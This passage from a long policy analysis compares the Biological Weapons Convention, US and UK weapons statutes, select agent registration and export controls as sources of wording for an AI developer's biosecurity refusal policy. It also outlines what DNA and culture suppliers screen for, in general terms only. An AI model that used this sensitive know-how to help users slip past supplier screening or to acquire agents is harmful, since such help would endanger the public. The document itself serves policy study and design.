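- Formulation. A reader has to find it in "develop" or "produce", or treat a finished preparation as a weapon under the second clause. All of these readings are reasonable, because a state that may not produce an agent for hostile use can hardly be free to prepare it for that use. But vaccines and diagnostic samples also need formulation, so the activity alone indicates little about purpose.
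- Deceiving a supplier. If the deception succeeds, the person has acquired something, and the treaty covers the acquisition if it has no peaceful justification. A scientist who lies on an order form to save time has not breached Article I. Nor does Article I cover someone who only tests whether a supplier's checks can be beaten.
- Release. The treaty's drafters left the use of biological weapons to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already banned it in war. In 1996, the treaty's members closed the gap by declaring that any use without a peaceful purpose is effectively a violation of Article I.

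### Why the criterion needs no list of agents

Lists of agents go out of date, as the changes to US research policies between 2014 and 2026 showed. The general-purpose criterion does not need a list because it applies to every biological agent and toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production". A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the ban by choosing an organism that officials have not listed. The treaty's ban also does not depend on whether a pathogen has been enhanced. Storing a natural pathogen for an attack violates Article I, while enhancing that pathogen during vaccine development may comply with it.

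The US research policy can therefore restrict work that the treaty allows and leave out work that it bans. It denies federal money for a peaceful experiment that meets the DGOF definition, and it mostly doesn't cover someone who grows an ordinary bacterium with hostile intent. Both results make sense because the treaty's drafters wanted to ban weapons without banning biology, whereas a funding agency also has to consider the risks of peaceful work.

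The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) explains that they have gradually elaborated on its provisions through "additional agreements and understandings" at these conferences. On Article I, they have mostly confirmed that the existing wording covers new science. In 1986 they agreed that the treaty applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones, and in 2006 they stated that Article I covers all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields of science. The same test would therefore apply to an organism designed with AI as to one from a soil sample.

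The wording that makes Article I durable also makes it vague. It sets no numerical limit on the quantity of an agent and has no official list of acceptable reasons. A researcher can check in a few seconds whether an agent is on a list, but deciding whether a quantity is justified takes some knowledge of what laboratories normally use.

### From states to individuals

Article I binds governments. Article IV requires each of them to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory and wherever else it has jurisdiction or control, but lets each country choose the form of the law. Some countries took years to pass one, including the United States, which joined the treaty in 1975 and passed its biological weapons statute in 1990. When the Rajneeshees contaminated restaurant food in 1984, federal prosecutors had no such statute and relied on a law against tampering with consumer products.

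In 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including the few that have not joined the treaty. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to "manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.

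This list is more useful to an AI developer than Article I because it names use and assistance. But the resolution does not define a biological weapon, so a country still needs the treaty's test or one of its own. A footnote also limits "means of delivery" to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for the purpose. That would exclude an envelope, although mailing the 2001 letters would still count as use.

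#### The US statute

The main US offense is in 18 U.S.C. 175, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. Subsection (a) prohibits knowingly developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring, acquiring, retaining or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same penalty. This description relies on the 2013 edition of the U.S. Code, whose text should still be current because a copy checked in January 2026 lists no amendments to the section after 2002.

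The verbs again cover acquisition and magnification but do not name formulation or release. However, a person who releases an agent will almost always have possessed it first, and a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 2332a, covers the use of weapons of mass destruction. Ideation becomes criminal only when it turns into an attempt, a threat or an agreement with someone else.

Subsection (c) adopts the treaty's test by defining "for use as a weapon" to include having an agent for any purpose other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". The treaty's Article I does not mention research separately. The U.S. Congress also stated in the 1990 act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research or development. A scientist doing DGOF research for peaceful purposes would therefore lose federal funding but would not normally commit this crime.

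Subsection (b) is a lesser offense, with a maximum of ten years in prison, but may be more useful to an AI developer. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify "under the circumstances". Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. Because the statute uses "or" where the treaty uses "and", an unjustified quantity is clearly enough by itself. However, the offense covers only possession and excludes agents that nobody has collected or extracted from nature.

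The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that section 175 prohibits knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organization. The section does not mention assisting an individual, so prosecutors would rely on the general law of aiding and abetting. A developer that copied only the assistance clause would not cover help given to a lone attacker, who is central to most companies' concerns about novices.

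#### The British statute

The United Kingdom's Biological Weapons Act 1974 follows Article I almost word for word. Nobody may "develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain" an agent or toxin "of a type and in a quantity" that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The act shows that a government can apply the treaty's definition to individuals almost unchanged.

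In 2001, the British Parliament made it an offense to transfer an agent, or arrange for somebody else to transfer one, if the agent is likely to serve a non-peaceful purpose and the person "knows or has reason to know" this. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge, so a supplier who ignored obvious warning signs could be guilty. An AI developer is in a somewhat similar position, since it provides something useful to a stranger whose plans it cannot see. However, the offense does not cover giving advice.

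A purpose test for individuals can also cover too much. The US chemical weapons statute has a similar exception for peaceful purposes, and federal prosecutors used the statute to charge a woman who had put irritating chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime, although its literal wording seemed to. A developer may want its model to refuse help with poisonings of any size, but the developer should not describe them all as attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

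### Laws on teaching and distributing information

Most of these offenses concern physical things rather than information, which is what a language model supplies. The closest US law is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999 mainly because of bomb-making instructions on the internet. It covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on how to do so. The definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, modified or not.

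Giving such information is a crime only if the person intends somebody to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way (Congressional Research Service, *Bomb-Making Online*, 2003). These conditions protect teachers, journalists and textbook writers, and without them the law would be much harder to reconcile with the constitutional right to free speech.

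Section 842(p) refers only to making and using a weapon. The Congressional Research Service thought a court might extend it to instructions on where and how to obtain the ingredients, and that such instructions would probably be punishable anyway as conspiracy or as aiding and abetting. The statute is therefore a poor source of wording for an AI developer's policy on the acquisition stage, even if a prosecutor could charge the conduct under another law. Magnification fits "making" fairly well, at least when the producer intends a weapon, and formulation probably fits too.

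Whether 842(p) could apply to an AI company is uncertain. Electronic distribution probably counts as distribution, but a company does not normally intend its users to commit violence, and its employees do not read most conversations. If a user announces a planned attack and the model helps, a prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew about the plan. A court might hold that software cannot legally know anything, or it might treat an ignored alert from the company's own filter as evidence of knowledge. The argument for knowledge would be stronger if employees had deliberately avoided looking.

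Section 54 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 prohibits instruction or training in making or using biological weapons, among others. Unlike under 842(p), the prosecution does not have to begin by proving a bad purpose. If the defendant offers evidence that the purpose had nothing to do with terrorism, the prosecution must then disprove it. The offense is therefore broader than 842(p), but also riskier for people with innocent reasons.

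The table compares the wording of these laws. None of them names formulation or the deception of suppliers.

| Text | Obtaining | Making | Release or use | Helping somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Acquire, retain | Develop, produce, stockpile | Means of delivery | Assisting states or international organizations (Article III) |
| Resolution 1540 | Acquire, possess | Manufacture, develop | Use | Assisting, financing or acting as an accomplice |
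| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Acquire, possess, retain | Develop, produce, stockpile | Delivery systems | Assisting a foreign state or an organization |
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 (UK) | Acquire, retain | Develop, produce, stockpile | Means of delivery | Transferring an agent |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Not named | Making, manufacture | Use | Teaching or distributing information |

### Judging purpose from text

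The main objection to borrowing a purpose test is that an AI developer cannot apply it, because the developer can inspect only a conversation, not a laboratory. Its model can usually identify the agent the user is asking about, which gives the developer some evidence of type. The developer learns the quantity only if the user mentions one. Its only evidence of justification is the user's own account, such as a claim to be a vaccine researcher, which anyone could make.

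This objection is serious, but it applies to some requests more than others. If a user states a hostile intention, the model can refuse even though the user may be joking or writing a novel, because wrongly refusing to give a novelist working instructions does little harm. A stated peaceful purpose is much weaker evidence because anyone can invent one. It becomes stronger if the company can verify it, for example by checking that the user works for an approved institution.

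A whole conversation also provides more evidence of purpose than a single question. Many people have good reasons to ask about a dangerous pathogen or about how suppliers check their customers, but far fewer have a good reason to hide their identity from a supplier when ordering that pathogen. A legitimate laboratory benefits when a supplier can confirm its identity, so a request for help hiding it calls for an explanation.

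That reasoning follows the structure of the possession offense in 18 U.S.C. 175(b), which depends on whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justifies a particular combination of facts under the circumstances. Nobody has to determine what the person privately intended. A developer could apply the same standard to requests, but would have to extend it from possession to acquiring, producing and formulating an agent, and consider the combination of things the user wants help with instead of the quantity possessed.

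A developer also needs less proof than a criminal court does. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt because a conviction can put someone in prison for life, whereas a user who is refused usually loses only some time. A model can therefore reasonably refuse on evidence far too weak to support a prosecution, provided that the developer does not treat every refusal as an accusation.

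The difference matters because hostile users are rare. Suppose that one in a million conversations about biology comes from someone planning an attack, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those conversations but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 11,000 innocent conversations for every hostile one it caught. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to a similar problem. A company could tolerate that ratio if a flag led only to a more cautious answer, but it could not reasonably report everyone it flagged to the police.

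If a model treats the lack of a known institution as a warning sign, it will also mistakenly refuse students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries more often than others. This would fit poorly with Article X of the treaty, which gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A company that adopts the ban in Article I has good reason to adopt this commitment as well.

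The purpose test is weakest when a hostile person needs to ask only one ordinary question. Someone who asks only how to grow a common bacterium gives no evidence of purpose, since a brewer or a student could ask the same question. A developer that wants to restrict such answers has to use another criterion, such as the danger of the agent or how detailed the answer would be.

### Borrowing from a treaty without inspectors

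Critics could also point out that the Biological Weapons Convention binds states and has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then secretly breached it for years by running a very large biological weapons program. A developer might wonder why the convention's definition would work in a chatbot when it did not restrain a government that had signed the treaty.

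The Soviet case shows a failure of enforcement more than of definition, since the existing definition was enough to show that the program was illegal once its existence was known. An AI developer receives the requests it has to judge through its own system, so it does not have to discover a hidden laboratory, and it can refuse requests without anyone else's agreement. The treaty's restriction to states also matters little, because the British statute has applied nearly the same words to individuals for more than fifty years.

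Because the treaty lacks verification, it has produced very few decisions on disputed cases. Inspectors and an international court would have had to decide many such cases, and their decisions would have shown what quantities and reasons are acceptable. A company that adopts the treaty's test therefore gets a good principle with few worked examples, and has to write the examples itself with the help of biologists.

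### The 2025 and 2026 meetings

In 2022, the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen it, covering seven topics that include compliance, national laws and new science. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, proposes another group to develop verification measures, some possibly legally binding, and a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. On national rules, it recommends that members develop measures against the deliberate misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies".

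The most prominent proposal on AI came from President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to spend less time analyzing the details and to use the political opening.

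The US government gave few details to analyze. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the treaty's meetings, reports that it submitted no working paper for the December 2025 session. At a lunchtime event on December 15, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary reports, flag problematic research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said that AI might eventually support verification too, but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. The working group did not finish its report that month, and the annual meeting of members afterward lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

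AI received more attention in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that governments' ability to prevent misuse of such capabilities might fall behind the capabilities themselves. His example concerned new agents, a risk that US research policy also emphasizes.

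The side events covered a wider range of risks. UNODA lists one by the United States and Germany on using AI to carry out the treaty, and another at which staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed diplomats. The briefing's organizers said AI was beginning to lower "tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse, a description that could apply as much to known agents as to new ones. Side events are not negotiations, though, and nothing said at them is binding.

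CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the secretariat's figure that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of the August session. They moved closer on verification by borrowing language from Article I to describe what future talks might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as one of the most contested subjects, with some members wanting easier access to technology and others wanting to keep the right to refuse exports.

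The working group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block the whole report. If the group adopts a report, the Tenth Review Conference would still have to decide on it in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would not report until the following review conference, which CBW Events dates to 2032.

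Outside the negotiations, opinions on AI differ. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on using AI to make such weapons disconnected from reality. The slow pace in Geneva somewhat supports his pessimism about a new agreement. But it hardly affects whether a developer can use Article I's definition of a biological weapon now, because that definition is not among the working group's seven topics, and the American proposal concerned AI as a tool for governments, not the information a model may give its users.

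## Controls on agents, equipment and technical knowledge

An AI developer can't easily apply a purpose test when a user reveals no purpose. Other laws restrict particular things, whatever their owner intends. The United States requires laboratories to register before they hold certain pathogens. Many governments also require licenses to export pathogens, the equipment for producing them and the related technical knowledge. These rules cover known agents and ordinary production, which the US research definition mostly omits. But officials wrote them for stored samples, shipments and blueprints, and their terms are awkward to apply to a chatbot.

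### Registering to hold a select agent

In 1995, an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing them was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996, Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous agents, and it extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture now jointly run these controls through the Federal Select Agent Program.

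A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any agent or toxin on the program's list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program also requires federal background investigations, staff training and federal review of certain restricted experiments. In 2022, 187 registered organizations had laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level, and eight had laboratories at the highest. Some were public health clinical laboratories, not research centers.

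The rules for agents that threaten people are in 42 CFR part 73, and the Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for plant and animal diseases. A laboratory needs approval before it sends a listed agent to another laboratory, and the recipient normally needs its own registration. Under 18 U.S.C. 175b, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years, and prosecutors do not have to show a hostile aim.

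The program therefore covers the acquisition of an unmodified agent more directly than any research policy does. It also covers genetic material that can produce infectious forms of listed viruses, so a person who builds such a virus from its published sequence must also register. Growing more of a listed agent counts as using it, but a registered laboratory approved for the work may do so lawfully.

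The main limitation of the select agent rules is that they cover only listed agents. The bacterium used in the 1984 salmonella attack is not listed, presumably because registration would burden the many hospital and food laboratories that handle it. Registration alone also would not have excluded the Justice Department's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, because his job gave him authorized access.

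A more basic problem for an AI developer is that the program regulates people who handle an agent. Explaining how to obtain or grow an agent does not count as possessing, using or transferring it, so a textbook author or an AI company does not have to register for doing so. A developer could still use the list to help a classifier recognize requests about dangerous agents. The list alone would be a crude rule, because historians, nurses and students all ask about listed agents. Registration could also be evidence that a customer has a legitimate reason to ask, but federal law keeps most registration details from the public, so the customer would have to provide the proof.

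### The Australia Group and US export law

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among exporting countries. It was formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and made some of them from materials bought abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, lists 42 participating countries in *Definitions of Terms*, part of its rules. These countries have agreed to adopt matching controls on certain chemicals, biological agents, manufacturing facilities, equipment and related technology. The arrangement is not a treaty, so each member has to write the common lists into its own law.

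The US version is in the Export Administration Regulations, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 text), they apply to nearly every item in the United States and to US-made items abroad. Most of those items can be exported without a license. An exporter has to check whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

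The list includes natural pathogens, modified or not. Under BIS's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, some toxins and genetic elements require an export license for every destination, including close allies such as Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The rules for production equipment are looser. BIS's *Export administration regulations*, which amended US rules to match the group's guidelines, required licenses to export biological equipment and related technology to all countries outside the group.

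Export license requirements apply even when the purpose is peaceful. In 2003, a federal jury convicted Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, on dozens of counts, including exporting plague bacteria to Tanzania without a license. He was sending samples to scientific colleagues, and nobody accused him of making a weapon. The shipment would have been lawful under the Biological Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, and it involved none of the seven outcomes in current US research policy.

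Equipment is harder to regulate this way. The Commerce Control List has an entry for equipment that can handle biological materials, but much of that equipment is also used to make vaccines, food ingredients and industrial enzymes. Technical specifications narrow the entry but cannot distinguish a vaccine factory from a weapons program that buys the same machine. Licensing works here because an official can investigate the buyer before deciding. If an AI developer turned the equipment list into a list of forbidden topics, its model would refuse to help many ordinary manufacturers without any such investigation.

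BIS also uses "dual use" differently from research policy. It applies the term informally to items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. Standard factory equipment can be dual-use in this sense even if nobody ever uses it in an experiment. An AI policy that restricts "dual-use biology" without defining the term could mean either sense.

Lists also fall behind science because the Australia Group's members must agree on a change and each government must then amend its own rules. BIS can shorten the delay by giving an unlisted item a temporary classification while it decides on a permanent one, but somebody must first notice that the item is dangerous. BIS has also updated its definition of the group unevenly. It dates its list of members to November 2013, yet the list includes India, which joined in 2018.

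### What "development", "production" and "use" mean

The Export Administration Regulations also control knowledge, which they call "technology". BIS defines this as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. It can take any form, including conversations, diagrams, formulas and computer files. The controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of items on the Commerce Control List, according to the rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*.

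The three main terms have specific meanings:

- "Development" covers all stages before serial production, such as design, design research, building and testing prototypes, and pilot production.
- "Production" covers all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has interpreted this to require all six, although some entries and rules name the activities separately and so cover each one alone.

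These definitions cover a product from design to maintenance. Making a second, larger batch of a natural bacterium by the same process as the first is plainly production, although it would normally result in none of the seven outcomes in the U.S. Government's research policy. The export definition therefore covers magnification, which none of the AI thresholds and laws compared earlier specifically mentions.

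The regulations' terms "development" and "production" also fit formulation reasonably well. Working out how to prepare an agent resembles development, and making the preparation resembles production. Neither term describes obtaining an existing agent, which the regulations control by licensing the shipment. "Use" is the most misleading of the three terms for anyone thinking about weapons. It refers mainly to running and maintaining equipment, so it would be the wrong definition for an AI developer to borrow to cover the release of an agent.

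The terms also need some adapting because they were written with manufactured goods in mind. "Overhaul" does not apply to a bacterium, and it is not obvious when a culture moves from prototype to serial production. A developer could keep the broad idea that help with making something counts even if the thing is not new, and replace the engineering examples with biological ones.

#### Knowledge peculiar to a controlled item

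The word "required" limits the controls considerably. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. Three production techniques together can reach only 399 megahertz, and a manufacturer needs two more to reach 400. Only those two are "required", because they are peculiarly responsible for the performance that brings the product under control. The first three fall outside these controls, even though the manufacturer also needs them.

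A pathogen normally has no such performance figure, and for items without one, BIS relies on the ordinary meaning of the item's description. It gives the example of a military aircraft, for which any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use" qualifies, however minor. By analogy, knowledge peculiar to producing a listed pathogen could qualify even if it seemed minor, but a technique that works equally well for harmless bacteria probably would not.

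This distinction would leave most biology teaching unrestricted, along with much of the help a novice needs, because general laboratory skills are useful for both harmless and dangerous agents. A developer that restricted only knowledge specific to dangerous agents would let its model teach everything else, and would have to decide whether that was acceptable once a user had revealed what the skill was for.

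### Published information and fundamental research

The largest exclusion is for information that is already public. *Published*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, excludes technology from the export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Making it available through libraries, open conferences or public websites counts, as does submitting a manuscript to a journal with the intention of publishing it.

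BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also excludes the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, if the researchers intend to publish them. Other exclusions cover patents and teaching in an academic institution's catalog courses. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that published information and fundamental research do not require a license.

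The exclusions for public information protect science, and licensing the export of information already in libraries would achieve little. But as a boundary for AI, they leave out most of the problem, because a model can give a novice uplift without revealing anything unpublished. The export regulations mainly consider whether information is public, while an AI developer wants to know whether the user could have applied it without help.

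The research exclusion also depends on whether a laboratory plans to publish. A result that scientists intend to publish falls outside the regulations, but the same result can come under control if they decide to keep it confidential, perhaps because it worries them. This makes sense for an export office, which can still protect confidential information. An AI developer that adopted the principle would treat anything posted online as unrestricted, even if more cautious scientists had withheld it.

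However, publication does not always end control. Some encryption software remains subject to the regulations after release. So do electronic files for making certain firearms, if someone posts them online ready to load into a machine that makes the weapon. BIS evidently considered how easily people could use such a file more important than whether it was public. Neither exception covers biology, but they give a developer a precedent for treating detailed, usable instructions differently from general information on the same subject.

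### Controls that depend on a known weapons purpose

BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, in 15 CFR 744.4, requires a license for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons anywhere in the world. This includes unlisted items, such as ordinary laboratory supplies, that normally need no license. BIS must deny the license if the export would make a material contribution to any of these activities.

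This control works well despite outdated lists and the fact that food and vaccine companies use the same equipment as a weapons maker, because it separates customers by what the exporter knows about their plans. But it covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to a sale from one American to another. The Oregon attack of 1984 and the anthrax attacks of 2001 both began inside the United States. The control also excludes published information, which is not subject to the regulations.

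A second rule covers people and companies as well as goods. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress directed the President to control US persons' activities connected with biological weapons, and BIS amended its regulations to do so in January 2021. The current text is in 15 CFR 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR). No US person may "support" the design, development or production of biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide" without a license. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

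The definition of support includes performing any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the weapons work. Its examples include ordering, buying, concealing, storing, financing and transporting. This definition fits what an AI system does much better than the select agent rules do. A subscription to a chatbot is a contract for a service, and help with ordering or buying is help with acquisition. Unlike section 744.4, the section does not mention stockpiling as a weapons activity, but storing something for a weapons maker can still count as support.

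The rule may also cover help to a lone attacker, because it applies to support for weapons "in" any country. The assistance clause of the main US criminal statute covers only help to a foreign state or an organization. It is less clear whether the United States counts as a "country or destination" under the rule, because the regulations deal mostly with foreign trade. A prosecutor with a domestic case would probably prefer the criminal statutes discussed earlier.

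It is also unclear whether repeating published facts can count as support. Another list of prohibited activities in the same section, on advanced computer chips, expressly excludes published information, but the weapons rule does not. BIS may have meant the weapons rule to be broader, since a service can help a weapons maker even if it uses only public knowledge. But one could equally argue that free speech protections require a clearer rule before the government can punish someone for passing on the contents of a library book.

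How these controls apply depends on what the company knows. BIS states that "knowledge" includes having reason to know, as well as positive knowledge. The full definition also covers being aware that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An exporter therefore cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs about a customer. As with 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is unclear what an AI company can legally know, but this lower standard would be easier to meet.

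The support definition has two clear advantages as a source of wording. It treats assistance as an activity in its own right, and it requires only that the assistance may benefit a weapons effort, even if it does not supply the decisive step. Its weakness, shared with other purpose tests, is that it applies only once the supplier has some reason to know about the weapon.

### The munitions category for adapted agents

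The State Department separately controls military goods under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to BIS, the Commerce Department's rules do not cover items that the State Department exclusively controls. Category XIV of the U.S. Munitions List includes biological agents, but it does not cover an ordinary sample of a natural pathogen merely because someone could misuse it.

An older version of the category covered agents adapted or modified to increase their ability to cause casualties in people or livestock, degrade equipment or damage crops. In 2016, the State Department replaced this general language with more specific criteria, some covering genetic modification and others covering listed agents physically modified or formulated in ways expected to make them more effective.

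The second group can include an agent that has not been genetically modified. This makes the munitions category one of the few legal texts that explicitly address the formulation of a known agent. It covers part of what the Fink report's term "weaponization" would have covered, but omits the earlier work of obtaining and growing an ordinary agent, which remains under the Commerce Department's rules. A developer would do better to borrow the older wording, because it describes the goal in plain language and does not require the public policy to repeat technical criteria.

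The State Department also controls "defense services", which include helping foreign persons design, produce or use items on the Munitions List. Under 22 CFR 124.1, this can apply even if the person helping uses only public information. The department therefore distinguishes information from help in applying it, much as researchers do when they measure uplift. The rule is less useful to a developer because it applies only when the recipient is foreign and the work concerns a military item.

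### Can a model's answer be an export of technology?

An AI model's answer could meet the Commerce Department's definitions of "technology" and "export." Technology can be in written form, and sending it out of the United States is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Oral and written exchanges count as releases. An engineer could need a license to email a foreign client unpublished instructions for producing a controlled item, and the definitions do not obviously exempt the same text when software writes it.

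Most of a model's answers about biology would still fall outside the controls because they contain published or general information. A new summary of public facts is probably excluded too, since the exclusion applies to the information and not just to the original document. Answers containing unpublished information, such as advice on why one company's process keeps failing, are harder to classify. A model does not reliably record where each part of an answer came from, so a developer may be unable to tell whether a suggestion repeats a journal article or is new.

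In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud services, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export, and that the provider was not the exporter of data its customers created. An AI company could cite this opinion if a customer only ran software on the company's machines. The argument would be weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own product supplies the answer.

Later measures cover access to AI models and their training. A January 2025 rule on the spread of AI technology added a provision that would bring certain foreign-produced model weights under US control. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the provision was still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS also warned that US persons might need a license to help certain foreign customers train models if they knew the models would be used for weapons of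 mass destruction. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on when a chatbot's individual answers are exports.

The First Amendment may also limit controls on technical knowledge. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, an export-control case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2005 that the law should generally protect speech that happens to help criminals, with a few exceptions, including information given to particular people the speaker knows are likely criminals and information that could facilitate extraordinarily grave harm, such as a biological attack. The first exception would support restricting a private answer to a user who has declared a hostile aim more readily than restricting a public textbook. Courts have not settled how such arguments apply to model-generated text.

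A company can decide what its model should answer without resolving these questions, because it may refuse requests that the government could not prohibit. It does need the answers to comply with the export rules. A safety policy that copied those rules would also treat people differently by nationality, so two students in the same American classroom could need different treatment because one is a citizen and the other is a visitor. That difference may matter for export control, but it is very weak evidence of which student is dangerous.

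### One question from three people

Suppose three people ask a US company's model what a manufacturer should plan for when moving a fermented drink from trial batches to factory production. One is an American student in Ohio, one works for a drinks company abroad, and one has just said that he wants to make a biological weapon. The model gives all three the same general answer, all of which is available in textbooks.

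| Person asking | Controls on listed technology | End-use control on items (744.4) | Control on US persons (744.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Do not apply: published information and no export | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Foreign company | Do not apply: published information | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Person with a stated hostile aim | Do not apply: published information | Probably does not apply, for the same reason | May apply, because the company may know that its service could assist a weapon |

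The select agent rules do not apply to any of the three people, because none of them possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent. The third person's statement matters only under the control on US persons, and it is uncertain whether that control applies to published information. Even if it does not, a developer can refuse him because of his stated aim.

Suppose the student and the foreign company ask a more specific question, about an unpublished problem with controlled equipment in a vaccine plant. The answer to the company might contain controlled technology and need a license, depending on the country. The same answer to the American student would not be an export. The company faces the stricter rule even though it makes vaccines and has shown no more sign of wanting a weapon than the student, who has shown none.

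## Supplier screening and help with getting past it

Export licensing and select agent registration both depend partly on private sellers, who see an order before any official does. Many sellers also run their own checks, and a user can ask an AI model for help deceiving or avoiding those checks. Such a request may not mention a weapon or an enhanced pathogen. The definitions discussed so far cover it only as a form of acquisition, if at all.

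### What suppliers check

A company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA compares each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, to detect customers who may be trying to build such an agent instead of obtaining a sample. The company also checks that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use for the order, because a sequence that would be alarming in an order from an unknown buyer may be routine for a vaccine laboratory. Its records help investigators trace material back to a buyer if something goes wrong.

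The checks happen at this point because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains, synthesis is where a sequence on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Some laboratories now make their own DNA on benchtop synthesizers, machines small enough for an ordinary workroom. Federal guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes, therefore recommends that the manufacturers of these machines check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers too. (ASPR is the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.)

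A culture collection, which stores living microorganisms and supplies samples to laboratories, knows what it is sending, so it mainly checks the customer. It confirms that the order comes from a real institution with suitable facilities and any permit or registration the law requires. Equipment sellers mostly ask who the buyer is, where the machine is going and what it is for, because an export may need a license.

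### The US rules

Companies began screening before governments asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first built a virus chemically. Private groups then wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. The protocol covers sequences, customers, records and when to alert the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set voluntary baseline standards for the whole industry.

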